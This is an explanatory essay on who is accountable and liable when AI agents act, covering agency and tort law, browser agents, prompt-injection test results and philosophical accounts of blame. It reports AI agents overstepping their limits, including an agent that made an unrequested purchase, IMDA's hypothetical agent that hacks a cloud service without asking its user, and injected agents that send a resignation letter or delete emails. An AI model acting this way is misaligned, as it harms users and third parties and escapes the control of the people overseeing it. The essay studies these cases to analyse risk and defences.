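# Can an AI agent be held accountable, and who is liable when it acts?

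## What do accountability and liability mean when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a payment account or a command line. People now use agents to shop, answer email, change files and log in to websites, often through the user's accounts. When an agent does damage, philosophers ask whether anyone deserves blame and lawyers ask who must pay. Both use the word "responsible" for these different questions, which is one reason the debate is hard to follow.

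In a typical small case from February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services to run the search, but it also placed an order, and the eggs arrived at his door. AARP, the American organisation for older people, put the bill at $31. OpenAI told the Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was tightening the step at which the agent asks for confirmation.

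Fowler was the user, the person who gives an agent a task and access to accounts or data. OpenAI was the developer, the company that built the model or the agent product (here, both). The grocery service was an outside party, and in a worse case it might have been the one to lose money. The egg purchase involved no separate deployer, meaning a business or person that runs an agent for its own purposes, often to deal with customers or the public. New York City was the deployer of MyCity, a chatbot for business owners. Farrar (2026) recounts in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that MyCity told owners they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips, although nobody at City Hall had written that answer.

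Some cases also involve an attacker. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, email or document that makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. But much also goes wrong without an attacker. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, retells the story of Shane Mac, a software executive who gave an agent read-only access to his personal bank accounts and told it to send him a monthly report in a private group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead posted his balance and biggest expenses in a company Slack channel called "Exec-team". It could do this because Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, and all his agents shared the same connections.

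"Developer" can cover several firms. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the company that trains the model from those that supply tools such as browser control, those that provide a platform for building agents, and those that assemble the finished product. Each controls something the others do not, so each can blame another. Agents can also pass work to other agents. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Farrar that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of subagents, and that no human can then easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

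### Three senses of "agent"

In computing, an agent is a system that acts with some independence. The OECD, as quoted by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says AI agents perceive and act upon their environment "with a degree of autonomy", using tools to reach specific goals. This definition does not include rights, duties or a mind.

In law, an agent is a person with authority to act for someone else, called the principal. For example, a lawyer who settles a claim for a client is the client's agent. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit cites the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American case law, which says that the principal agrees to have another person act for him and under his control, and that person accepts. Both parties must therefore be able to agree to something. IMDA likewise describes agency as a relationship between two legal persons. A legal person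 is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, including a company. Operator was working for Fowler in the ordinary sense, but under these definitions it was not his agent.

In moral philosophy, an agent is a being that others can fairly judge for what it does, such as an ordinary adult but not a storm. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever be an agent in this sense, and the computing definition of an agent doesn't settle the question.

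Switching between these meanings can make a faulty argument look sound. One such argument is that Fowler must pay for the eggs because Operator was his agent and a principal is bound by what his agent does. Operator was his agent in the software sense, but the rule about principals applies to people with authority. Even a human agent generally binds the principal only within the authority the principal gave, or led others to believe he had given, and Fowler had asked for a search. He may still owe the money on another ground, such as the terms he accepted when he opened the grocery account.

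A company may try to avoid liability by arguing that its AI system is responsible for its own actions. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that a Canadian airline told a tribunal that its chatbot, which had misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy, was a "separate legal entity". No human wrote the chatbot's answer, but that didn't make the chatbot legally responsible for it, and the tribunal held the airline liable. California has since barred a version of this argument by statute. From 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker McKenzie notes that they can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the claimant's share of the fault.

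Lawyers can also confuse a company that acts as an agent with the tools it supplies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which supplies employers with AI tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Because Workday is a company, it can be both an agent in the legal sense and a defendant. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit interprets the ruling to mean that Workday's tools could function as the employer's agent, but that would make the agent a tool, which can't be sued, rather than the company.

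### What accountability consists of

Being accountable means being open to demands from other people to explain one's conduct, repair the harm it did, and bear a sanction for it. A sanction is a penalty that a court or other people impose because of what someone did. Legal sanctions include damages, fines and prison, and social ones include blame, lost trust and exclusion. One of these demands can be met without the others. OpenAI's statement about the eggs was an explanation, while giving Fowler his $31 back would be repair. The unflattering column was a mild sanction.

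An agent that gives reasons for an action has not necessarily explained it in this sense. IMDA gives a hypothetical case in which a user, Alice, tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. She always instructs it to check with her before any sensitive or high-impact step. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other customers' documents in the process. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent identified the hack as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but noted that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

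That reads like a person accounting for a decision, but IMDA cautions that such text may not accurately represent the process that produced the action. Even an accurate record would not compensate anyone for harm. IMDA takes as a starting point, without arguing for it, that AI agents "cannot be meaningfully held accountable for harm". In places it also uses "accountability" more narrowly, to mean placing liability on whoever took on an obligation or was at fault, and it treats compensation and deterrence as separate aims.

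Someone who is accountable for a harm has usually also caused it, is morally responsible for it (a fitting target of praise or blame) and is liable for it, but each of these can be true without the others. Suppose a bank in Hong Kong runs an agent that handles routine account work. One night the agent freezes a shopkeeper's account by mistake, so she misses a payment and loses a supply contract.

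The agent caused the loss, but on the usual view it bears no other responsibility for it. The bank's insurer is liable because its policy requires it to pay, but it had no part in the event, did nothing wrong and has no conduct to explain. A rival shopkeeper had met the same fault the day before, guessed that she would be next, and kept quiet because he wanted the contract. He deserves blame, but he didn't freeze anything, the common law puts him under no general duty to warn a stranger, and nobody asks him to explain himself because nobody knows what he knew.

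Hong Kong's banking supervisor expects boards and senior management to "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions", as quoted in Solicitors Journal. The chair of the bank's board may have approved sensible controls and may owe the shopkeeper nothing personally, but she still has to explain the freeze to the supervisor and could lose her post over it. Solicitors Journal notes that accountability to a regulator may inform who is legally liable but does not settle it.

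### The kinds of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair a harm or a breach, or to undergo punishment for it. Only a legal person can have one. England and Wales, Singapore, the United States, Canada and the European Union differ on a good deal else, but none of them treats an AI agent as a legal person. The Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, draws the consequence in *AI and the Law* (2025): nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, so a claimant or prosecutor has to find a human being or an organisation who can answer for it. (The Commission also floated legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option, according to Legal Futures, in *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality*.)

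Attribution is the legal step of treating an act by a machine or another person as one's own. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000, which deals with electronic signatures, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", programs that act without a human reviewing each step. Such a contract does not fail merely because a program made it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Baker McKenzie points out that this leaves the courts to decide when attribution is appropriate.

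Banks seem to apply a rougher rule. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (2026), Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, says that once a customer has authorised an AI to act, banks treat a wrong purchase as the customer's responsibility. Painter has a product to sell and Kiplinger cites no particular bank's terms, so this is thin evidence about banking practice. It does show that, for a shopper, attribution means the agent's purchase counts as the customer's own.

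Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her a kind of loss that a reasonable person could have foreseen. The Law Commission applies this to an imaginary household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Nobody can work out why it did so, and it had passed an enormous number of tests without hurting anyone. The makers' best defence is that they took every reasonable precaution. If they did, they breached no duty and are not liable in negligence. They might also argue that they could not have foreseen the injury, but this is a weaker defence. The test is whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if unlikely, and a robot cleaning near an infant could plainly hurt it.

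Strict liability is liability without proof of carelessness. In a product case, the claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, so the infant's family would have to prove that the robot was defective, but not that its makers were careless. An older example is *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case of 1868 in which water from a burst reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine. Under the rule from that case, a landowner who brings a dangerous thing onto the land is liable if it escapes, however careful the landowner was. Some members of IMDA's working group found the escaping water a useful analogy for an agent that behaves unexpectedly, but others were wary of classing AI agents as dangerous things.

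Vicarious liability makes one person liable for a wrong done by another, most often an employer for an employee. In English law it probably does not apply to AI agents, although it seems suited to them. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on this question, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Taskforce is an industry-led group whose statements do not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited its earlier ones.

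According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), one person can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable. An AI tool is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does, though an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some victims can rely instead on a "non-delegable" duty, which whoever owes it cannot discharge by handing the work to someone or something else. A hospital's duty to treat its patients safely is an example. *AI and liability* says a hospital would probably be liable for harm done by an AI in breach of that duty, even if it had been careful in allowing the AI's use. In the United States, Baker McKenzie sees the rules on employers and principals as pointing towards liability for the company behind an AI agent, but it names no decision that applies vicarious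 liability to software, so for now this is an argument by analogy.

Under each of these routes, only a person or an organisation can be liable, and sometimes nobody is. The Law Commission uses the term "liability gap" for cases where an AI system causes harm and no natural or legal person is liable for it. Whoever suffered the loss then bears it. The Commission does not assume that every gap needs filling, because the law already leaves plenty of harm caused by people uncompensated.

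## Why trust a friend with a logged-in browser but not an AI agent?

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an "agent mode" in which ChatGPT clicks, types and moves between pages for the user, including on sites where the user is already logged in. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published a social media post about prompt injection. He said users should eventually be able to trust the agent with their browser as they would trust their "most competent, trustworthy, and security-aware colleague or friend".

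The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025) objected to the comparison in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He wrote that he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser "only because there are social consequences if they abuse that trust". Nobody can hold an AI system accountable in that way. OpenAI still kept the goal, and repeated it almost word for word that December in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

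The idea is much older than browser agents. Earlier the same year, Willison (2025) wrote in *A computer can never be held accountable* about a page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course. According to the page, a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The Twitter user @bumblebike seems to have first shared it in February 2017, after finding it among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times and could not find it, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but the evidence is a photograph and one person's word.

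A manager has to answer to other people for a decision, and the IBM page rules out giving that job to something that cannot answer. Willison instead wants to stop anyone with access to his accounts from misusing them, so the threat of a sanction matters more to him than an explanation afterwards.

He made the point in two sentences and moved on. Spelled out, the argument needs something like these steps:

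1. Whoever holds a logged-in browser can do its owner serious harm.
2. The prospect of social consequences keeps a friend from doing that harm.
3. An AI agent faces no such consequences.
4. Nothing else can do for an agent what the prospect of consequences does for a friend.
5. So it is reasonable to lend a logged-in browser to a friend and unreasonable to lend it to an AI agent.

Willison never states step 4, but his "only" suggests it. The conclusion needs this step, because without it an agent might be safe for some other reason. His wider scepticism about browser agents is based on prompt injection, so it would stand even if every step above were false.

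### What a logged-in browser hands over

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a small file, usually a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats any request that carries the cookie as coming from the account holder. A friend who uses the browser therefore doesn't need a password to read the owner's messages or order goods on the owner's card. An open email account gives especially broad access, since many other sites send password-reset links there.

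An agent in the same browser gets the same powers. OpenAI says a hijacked agent could forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud. Websites may have trouble telling when an agent is using the browser. In *8 posts tagged "browser-agents"*, Willison observed that Atlas identified itself to websites with exactly the same text as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some sites object to users giving agents this access, as Amazon did when it sued the AI company Perplexity over its browser agent.

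OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, take the loan further. OpenAI launched them on 29 September 2026, and *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as "always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility". Responsibility here means a workload, since a dot can't be held accountable for anything. OpenAI says a dot can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own browser running on OpenAI's computers.

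Since 2 December 2026, a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with the user's saved logins, once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the AI model never sees the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password. Hiding the password protects the user only partly, because the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The user approves the login once rather than at every visit, and a thief with access to the open session could do most of what they would want the password for.

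Such agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI offered Dots to customers on more expensive plans before opening them to adult ChatGPT Plus subscribers on the day it added saved logins. Anthropic began testing its browser agent, an extension called Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, every paid Claude plan now includes the extension, which works through the user's existing logins. It is less clear how many subscribers have let an agent into their accounts.

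### Betrayal and being fooled

A friend with your browser could harm you by betraying you or by falling for a trick. Social consequences mostly deter betrayal. Suppose the friend sees a convincing fake message from your bank and types in the code it asks for. He didn't mean to hurt you, and fear of losing your friendship would not have shown him that the message was fake. It might have made him slow down and ring you first, which would help, but careful people fall for scams too.

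Prompt injection is closer to a trick than to a betrayal. A language model receives its user's instructions and the text of a web page in one stream, and Willison wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet shown a convincing way to make a model tell the two apart. That December, OpenAI described an attack found by an AI system it had trained to look for weaknesses in Atlas before outsiders found them. The system planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions in it, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The agent had nothing to gain from this, so it had no motive that a threat of punishment could have counteracted.

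*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by two OpenAI staff members, reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or tricking people into doing what the attacker wants. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to mislead the worker, so it caps the refunds and has other systems flag suspicious messages. It would do this even if every worker were honest and afraid of being fired.

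So step 2 is true of betrayal but has little to do with the danger that worries Willison most. That doesn't make it safe to lend an agent your browser, and we should still ask how easily an agent is fooled compared with a friend. The agent has one disadvantage here that is unrelated to accountability. A trick that works on a model may work against everyone who uses that model, whereas a con artist has to deceive each person separately. Willison sees a partial remedy in OpenAI's ability to watch for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly, though this doesn't help the first people attacked.

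Sanctions matter more when an agent oversteps without an attacker's involvement. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking an Anthropic model to find out why a stray scrollbar had appeared in a program he was writing. He stepped away and came back to see the agent opening windows in his regular Firefox browser, though he hadn't told it to use a browser. It did no damage and was, loosely, doing what he had asked. But a friend who did the same would expect a reprimand, and people learn many unwritten limits from reprimands or the fear of them. An agent has to get those limits from its training and settings.

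### Relying on things that nobody can punish

People use lifts and brakes every day without being able to punish either. They rely on the record of earlier lifts and brakes, on testing, and on law that makes the manufacturer pay if a defective part hurts someone. This is a counterexample to step 4, because it shows that if a machine is reliable enough and somebody is responsible for it, it need not matter that the machine can't be punished.

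A defender of Willison could say that relying on a lift is different from trusting a friend. The philosopher Annette Baier drew this distinction in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). On her account, to trust someone is to depend on their goodwill towards you. You can rely on people without trusting them, for example by counting on their habits or their fear. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular walks as a clock, and if he had slept in one day they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. Shoppers who count on security guards to deter anyone from poisoning the food have, Baier thought, stopped trusting their fellow customers.

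Baier's distinction between trust and reliance is a problem for Willison's explanation. If only the social consequences keep his friend honest, he is relying on the friend's fear, which is not trust in Baier's sense. Most people who lend a friend their laptop probably believe the friend wishes them well, and would feel betrayed, not just inconvenienced, if they turned out to be wrong.

This is awkward for Stuckey too. OpenAI can't offer the kind of trust people have in friends unless an AI agent can have goodwill toward its user, and that is a question about minds that better security won't settle. It can offer an agent that users can rely on, which may be all they need to get the shopping done, but it has to justify that reliance as a brake manufacturer would, with evidence that the product works.

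The comparison to brakes has a serious problem, however, because attackers look for an agent's weakest point, which rust does not do in a braking system. Willison's rule of thumb is that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. A door lock is a fairer comparison. Nobody can punish a lock either, and a skilled burglar can open most of them. People still rely on locks because burglary takes time, the burglar risks arrest, and each break-in gives access to only one house. An attacker who plants text on a web page runs much less risk and can try as often as they like.

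In August 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against 123 attack cases, covering 29 scenarios, in a mode where the agent acted without asking permission. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that 23.6% of the attacks succeeded and that new safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got the agent to delete the user's emails. Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and thought such an extension could probably never be made safe.

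The rates have fallen a long way since then. These are Anthropic's figures for the share of attacks that succeeded against its browser agent:

| When | What Anthropic tested | Model alone | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The pilot version, 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5, against an attacker that adapts its methods | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5, against stronger attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
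| 2026 | Opus 5, against the same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

In the August row, "model alone" means the agent without the new safeguards. One safeguard scans web content for hidden instructions and warns the model, and the other checks each action against the user's request before the agent takes it. Together they cut successful attacks on Opus 5 to zero. With both in place, 0.3% of attacks still succeeded against another model, Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic calls low-severity. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported.

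The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the most instructive. With the best safeguards of November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks. When Anthropic later tested it against attacks devised by professional testers, the same model with the safeguards of that time let through 16.7%. Anthropic had also changed some settings and the grading method, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the gap probably comes from better attacks. A low rate applies only to the model and attacks tested, and later attacks may be more effective.

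The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with both safeguards on, compared with 3.7% without them. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet on the web, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

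Attackers can succeed much more often if they keep trying. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that a single attack on an older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have done much better, but an average over single attempts still understates the risk to any system that attackers can target repeatedly.

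Step 4 looked stronger in October 2025 than it does now. Agents have become much harder to fool in a year, even though nobody has found a way to punish them. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic still calls it a moving target. The published rates also don't show how often a competent, security-aware friend would fall for the same attacks, which is the comparison Stuckey's goal requires. That rate is surely not zero, so an agent could be far from perfect and still be safer to trust with a logged-in browser than most people's friends, at least against attacks of this sort.

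### Punishing the maker instead

Step 3 is correct about the agent itself, but behind the agent is a company that can be punished. Customers can leave, journalists can damage its reputation, and courts can order it to pay. The law already sanctions companies, even though they can't be imprisoned. A cleaning firm that holds a key to your flat may be a closer comparison than a friend. You may never meet the cleaner, and you would have little power to punish a stranger anyway. You give the firm your key because it would lose business if things went missing.

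Some evidence suggests that the prospect of trouble changes how developers build agents. In August 2025, Anthropic limited its Chrome extension to a small group because its tests had gone badly, and it blocked the agent from financial sites. It now adds each successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent in late 2025 after its automated attacker found a new class of attack. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this even without a threat of liability, so there is little basis for crediting the law.

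Sanctions on a company also work differently from the ones Willison had in mind. His friend thinks about Willison's account in particular, while a developer thinks about failure rates across all its users and has reason to tolerate failures that would cost it more to prevent than to allow. How many it tolerates depends on how much of the users' losses it bears. If a customer whose agent buys the wrong thing has to pay for it, as the head of Nametag said banks assume, the developer loses little beyond some goodwill.

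Developers also acknowledge that some risk stays with the user. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* describes warnings for features with risks the industry has not fully addressed, especially prompt injection. It says some users may be comfortable with these risks and should be able to decide for themselves, but a cleaning firm that said the same about theft would lose many of its customers.

### Lending less

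If an agent is fairly reliable and its maker is only partly accountable, the obvious response is to give the agent less access. Stuckey described two ways to do this in Atlas, and OpenAI's agents also ask for confirmation before certain steps.

In logged-out mode, the agent browses without access to the user's accounts. This removes most of what step 1 depends on, because an attacker who hijacks the agent has no open session to use. Willison called the mode "very smart" and uses his own coding agents in much the same way. But many of the tasks people want done require access to an account. For those, Stuckey recommended giving the agent narrow jobs on very trusted sites. Asking it to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than asking it to go through your email and do whatever is needed, because a vague instruction gives planted text more room to steer the agent.

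Confirmations make the agent stop and ask before a consequential step, such as making a purchase or sending an email. Dots are supposed to ask before a payment or booking, and Xcelcor reports that users must do the most sensitive things themselves, such as changing a password or transferring money. Confirmations don't help if the agent skips them, as Operator did when it bought Fowler's eggs.

Stuckey said that watch mode, which is for sensitive sites, requires the user to keep the page open and watch, and pauses the agent if the user moves to another tab. When Willison tried it with an online bank and with GitHub, a site where programmers store code, Atlas kept working both times after he switched to another application. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, instead describes watch mode as requiring users to confirm sensitive actions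 such as payments. If a technology reporter and a specialist describe the same safety feature differently, ordinary users can hardly be expected to know what it does for them. OpenAI has since added Lockdown Mode, which is meant to curb data theft through prompt injection (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*).

In December 2025, Willison let an AI agent use his own logged-in browser. He signed in to Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for his website, and asked Claude in Chrome to find a setting he had lost track of. It took the agent under two minutes. He remained deeply sceptical of such tools and wrote that he had watched it "like a hawk". His close supervision substituted for accountability, but he is an expert on this kind of attack and was watching for less than two minutes. His experience doesn't show how well people supervise machines over longer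 periods.

Willison makes roughly the same complaint about the controls as a whole. Logged-in mode leaves security decisions to users, which he calls "an unfair burden to place on almost any user". Stuckey had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and hoped that everyone would learn responsible habits. Willison replied that the average user never really learned to avoid viruses, and that efforts to stop them have worked better on phones, where the system tightly restricts what any program can do.

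The complaint seems right to me as far as the advice about trusted sites goes.

A trusted site can still show text written by strangers, in reviews, comments and emails, and a user can't check all of it for hidden instructions before an agent reads it.

Developers have started to take back some of this burden. The Chrome extension used to ask its user before every high-risk step. By default, it now takes any action that a second AI system judges to be safe and in line with the request, although users can switch this off and approve actions themselves. This spares users repeated prompts that many would have approved without reading. But it also hands the checking to another system that nobody can punish, and it weakens the case for blaming the user when an action causes damage, because the user never saw it.

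## Can an AI system deserve blame?

The threat of punishment may have no effect on an AI agent, but that doesn't settle whether the agent could deserve blame. A thief who escapes abroad still deserves blame even if he is never punished, and a scapegoat is punished without deserving it.

In IMDA's story about Alice, her agent hacks a cloud service to get her into a class and exposes customers' documents. If a human assistant had done the same, Alice and those customers would blame him. Most people would probably not blame the agent, but they would give different reasons, some much better than others.

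### The usual conditions

Philosophers long discussed moral responsibility mainly as part of the problem of free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, they asked what free will is and whether anyone could have it if earlier causes determine everything. Recent work often sets determinism aside and asks whom we can fairly blame, and for what.

Two conditions for blame go back to Aristotle, who excused what people do under force or in ignorance. The person must have had control over the act, so a driver whose brakes fail without warning isn't to blame for the crash. The person must also have known what they were doing, or been in a position to know. A nurse who injects the wrong drug has an excuse if the manufacturer mislabelled it, but not if she didn't read the label.

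A toddler who pulls the cat's tail on purpose has control and knows what he is doing, but nobody seriously blames him, because he doesn't grasp why it is wrong. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza make this kind of understanding part of control itself. On their account, people control an act in the sense that matters for blame if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

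Responding to reasons means both recognising them and being able to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for recognising reasons than for acting on them. The reasons someone recognises must form a pattern that an observer could make sense of, and some of them must be moral. A shoplifter who would put a coat back if one guard were watching, but keep it if two were, isn't following reasons. For acting, the same process need only be one that would lead the person to act differently in at least one situation where there was good reason to.

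The requirement that the process be one's own excludes cases of hypnosis and secret manipulation. Roughly, people make the process their own by coming to see themselves as the source of their actions and as fair targets for other people's reactions.

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* applies a simpler version to machines and organisations. To be fit to bear responsibility, an entity must be able to make moral judgements about its choices and act on them, have the information needed for those judgements, and control which option it takes. Neither version requires the entity to feel anything.

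### Resentment and criticism

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson began from how people hold one another responsible. He described attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show each other. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives you reason to resent him. In *Free Will X*, a set of lecture notes on Strawson, Holton distinguishes resentment from anger. You can be angry with a printer, but to resent it you would have to think it had treated you badly.

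People stop resenting someone who harmed them if they learn that the person meant no ill will, and only slipped or didn't know. They also stop if the person is a small child or has a severe mental illness. In those two cases they take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. Most users probably take that attitude to an AI agent already, and look for a setting to change when it makes a stupid mistake.

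Widespread resentment of AI agents does not seem enough to make them responsible. It would be enough if, as some readers take Strawson to mean, being responsible just is being someone whom others resent and forgive. But resentment only makes sense towards something that can have an attitude to us, so villagers who resent their river for flooding are mistaken. Whether an AI agent can have such an attitude is the point in dispute.

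Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) suggests an answer in between. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that, on Watson's view, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her for it.

If testers put Alice's agent through the same night a thousand times and it hacked the service in most runs, they could reasonably describe it as ranking its user's convenience above strangers' privacy, and criticise it for that. If such a ranking amounts to valuing something, the hack is attributable to the agent. Whether anyone could fairly sanction the agent is a separate question. Some philosophers reject Watson's distinction and think there is only one kind of moral responsibility, but the distinction helps with a case like this.

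### Blaming something that feels nothing

The best-known argument against blaming machines comes from military ethics. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft made no targeting error and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow asks whether anyone could try the aircraft for a war crime.

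Sparrow starts from the claim that to hold someone responsible is to treat them as a proper object of blame or praise, and therefore of punishment or reward. That makes no sense unless we can at least imagine punishing them. He considers docking the machine's wages, if it had any, restraining it, giving it electric shocks and destroying it. He thinks none of these would be punishment unless the machine suffered, and suffered in a way that could move us. If we later learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished and owed it compensation.

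This is part of an objection to military robots that Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls "no appropriate subject of punishment". The objection also covers programmers and commanders.

Sparrow requires only that punishment be conceivable, so the fact that people blame the dead is not a counterexample. Nobody can punish a dead tyrant, but he was once the kind of being that others could punish. The link between punishment and suffering is easier to dispute. Punishment can also protect the public, reform the offender, discourage others and express condemnation. Only retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, strictly requires an offender who can suffer. Sparrow acknowledges that he is assuming the most plausible theories of punishment involve suffering. A reader who rejects that assumption can agree with him that machines feel nothing and still think it possible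 to blame them.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers works better, though it supports a different conclusion. A child with a gun makes choices that his commander doesn't fully control, but he can't grasp the full moral meaning of what he does. Sparrow expects machines to occupy this middle ground for the foreseeable future. But child soldiers escape blame because of what they don't understand, even though they can suffer, so the comparison supports making understanding a condition for blame.

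*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that understanding depends on feeling. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are something like partial zombies, and that no zombie could be a moral agent. In Véliz's view, you can't understand what it means to hurt someone unless you know from experience what pain is like. You also can't act for a moral reason unless something matters to you, and nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, it is following an instruction. It isn't acting because the person's arms ache, since it has no idea what an aching arm is like.

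Some of Véliz's supporting points are now dated. She wrote that you can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. She also expected software that imitates morality to follow crude rules in place of moral reasons, such as never making people cry except when vaccinating children, and to go wrong wherever the programmers had forgotten an exception. Language-model agents don't work from lists like that. If you tell one that a task will hurt a stranger, it may well change its plan, even if nobody foresaw the case. Prompt injection exploits this same responsiveness to text. Véliz could concede all this, because a model that produced flawless moral arguments might still be a zombie, with no conscious experience.

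Véliz's evidence that moral agency requires sentience is weaker than it first appears. She points to psychopaths, who can be intelligent and talk fluently about morality but lack remorse and sympathy. They show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. But psychopaths feel pleasure and pain, which is all Véliz means by sentience, so a lack of sentience can't explain why they fall short as moral agents. They lack concern for others, and it remains an open question whether something could have that concern without feeling anything.

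Véliz also worries that people who blame algorithms will excuse the designers, and she calls punishing a robot "mere staging". Her worry is a good reason to be careful about how we talk about blame, but it isn't evidence about whether machines can deserve it.

### Purposes that came from someone else

Feeling plays almost no part in Johnson's 2006 argument in *Computer systems*. She uses the standard account of action, in which an agent's beliefs, desires and intention to act cause it to do something that affects someone it can harm or help. Johnson grants that computers do things, that their internal states cause what they do, and that people get hurt. She denies that computers have mental states, and especially that they ever intend to act.

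Johnson illustrates the point with John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires. Both think a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun at hand. Only John shoots, because he formed an intention to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious. Some computer programs are unpredictable too, but she thinks we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters for morality.

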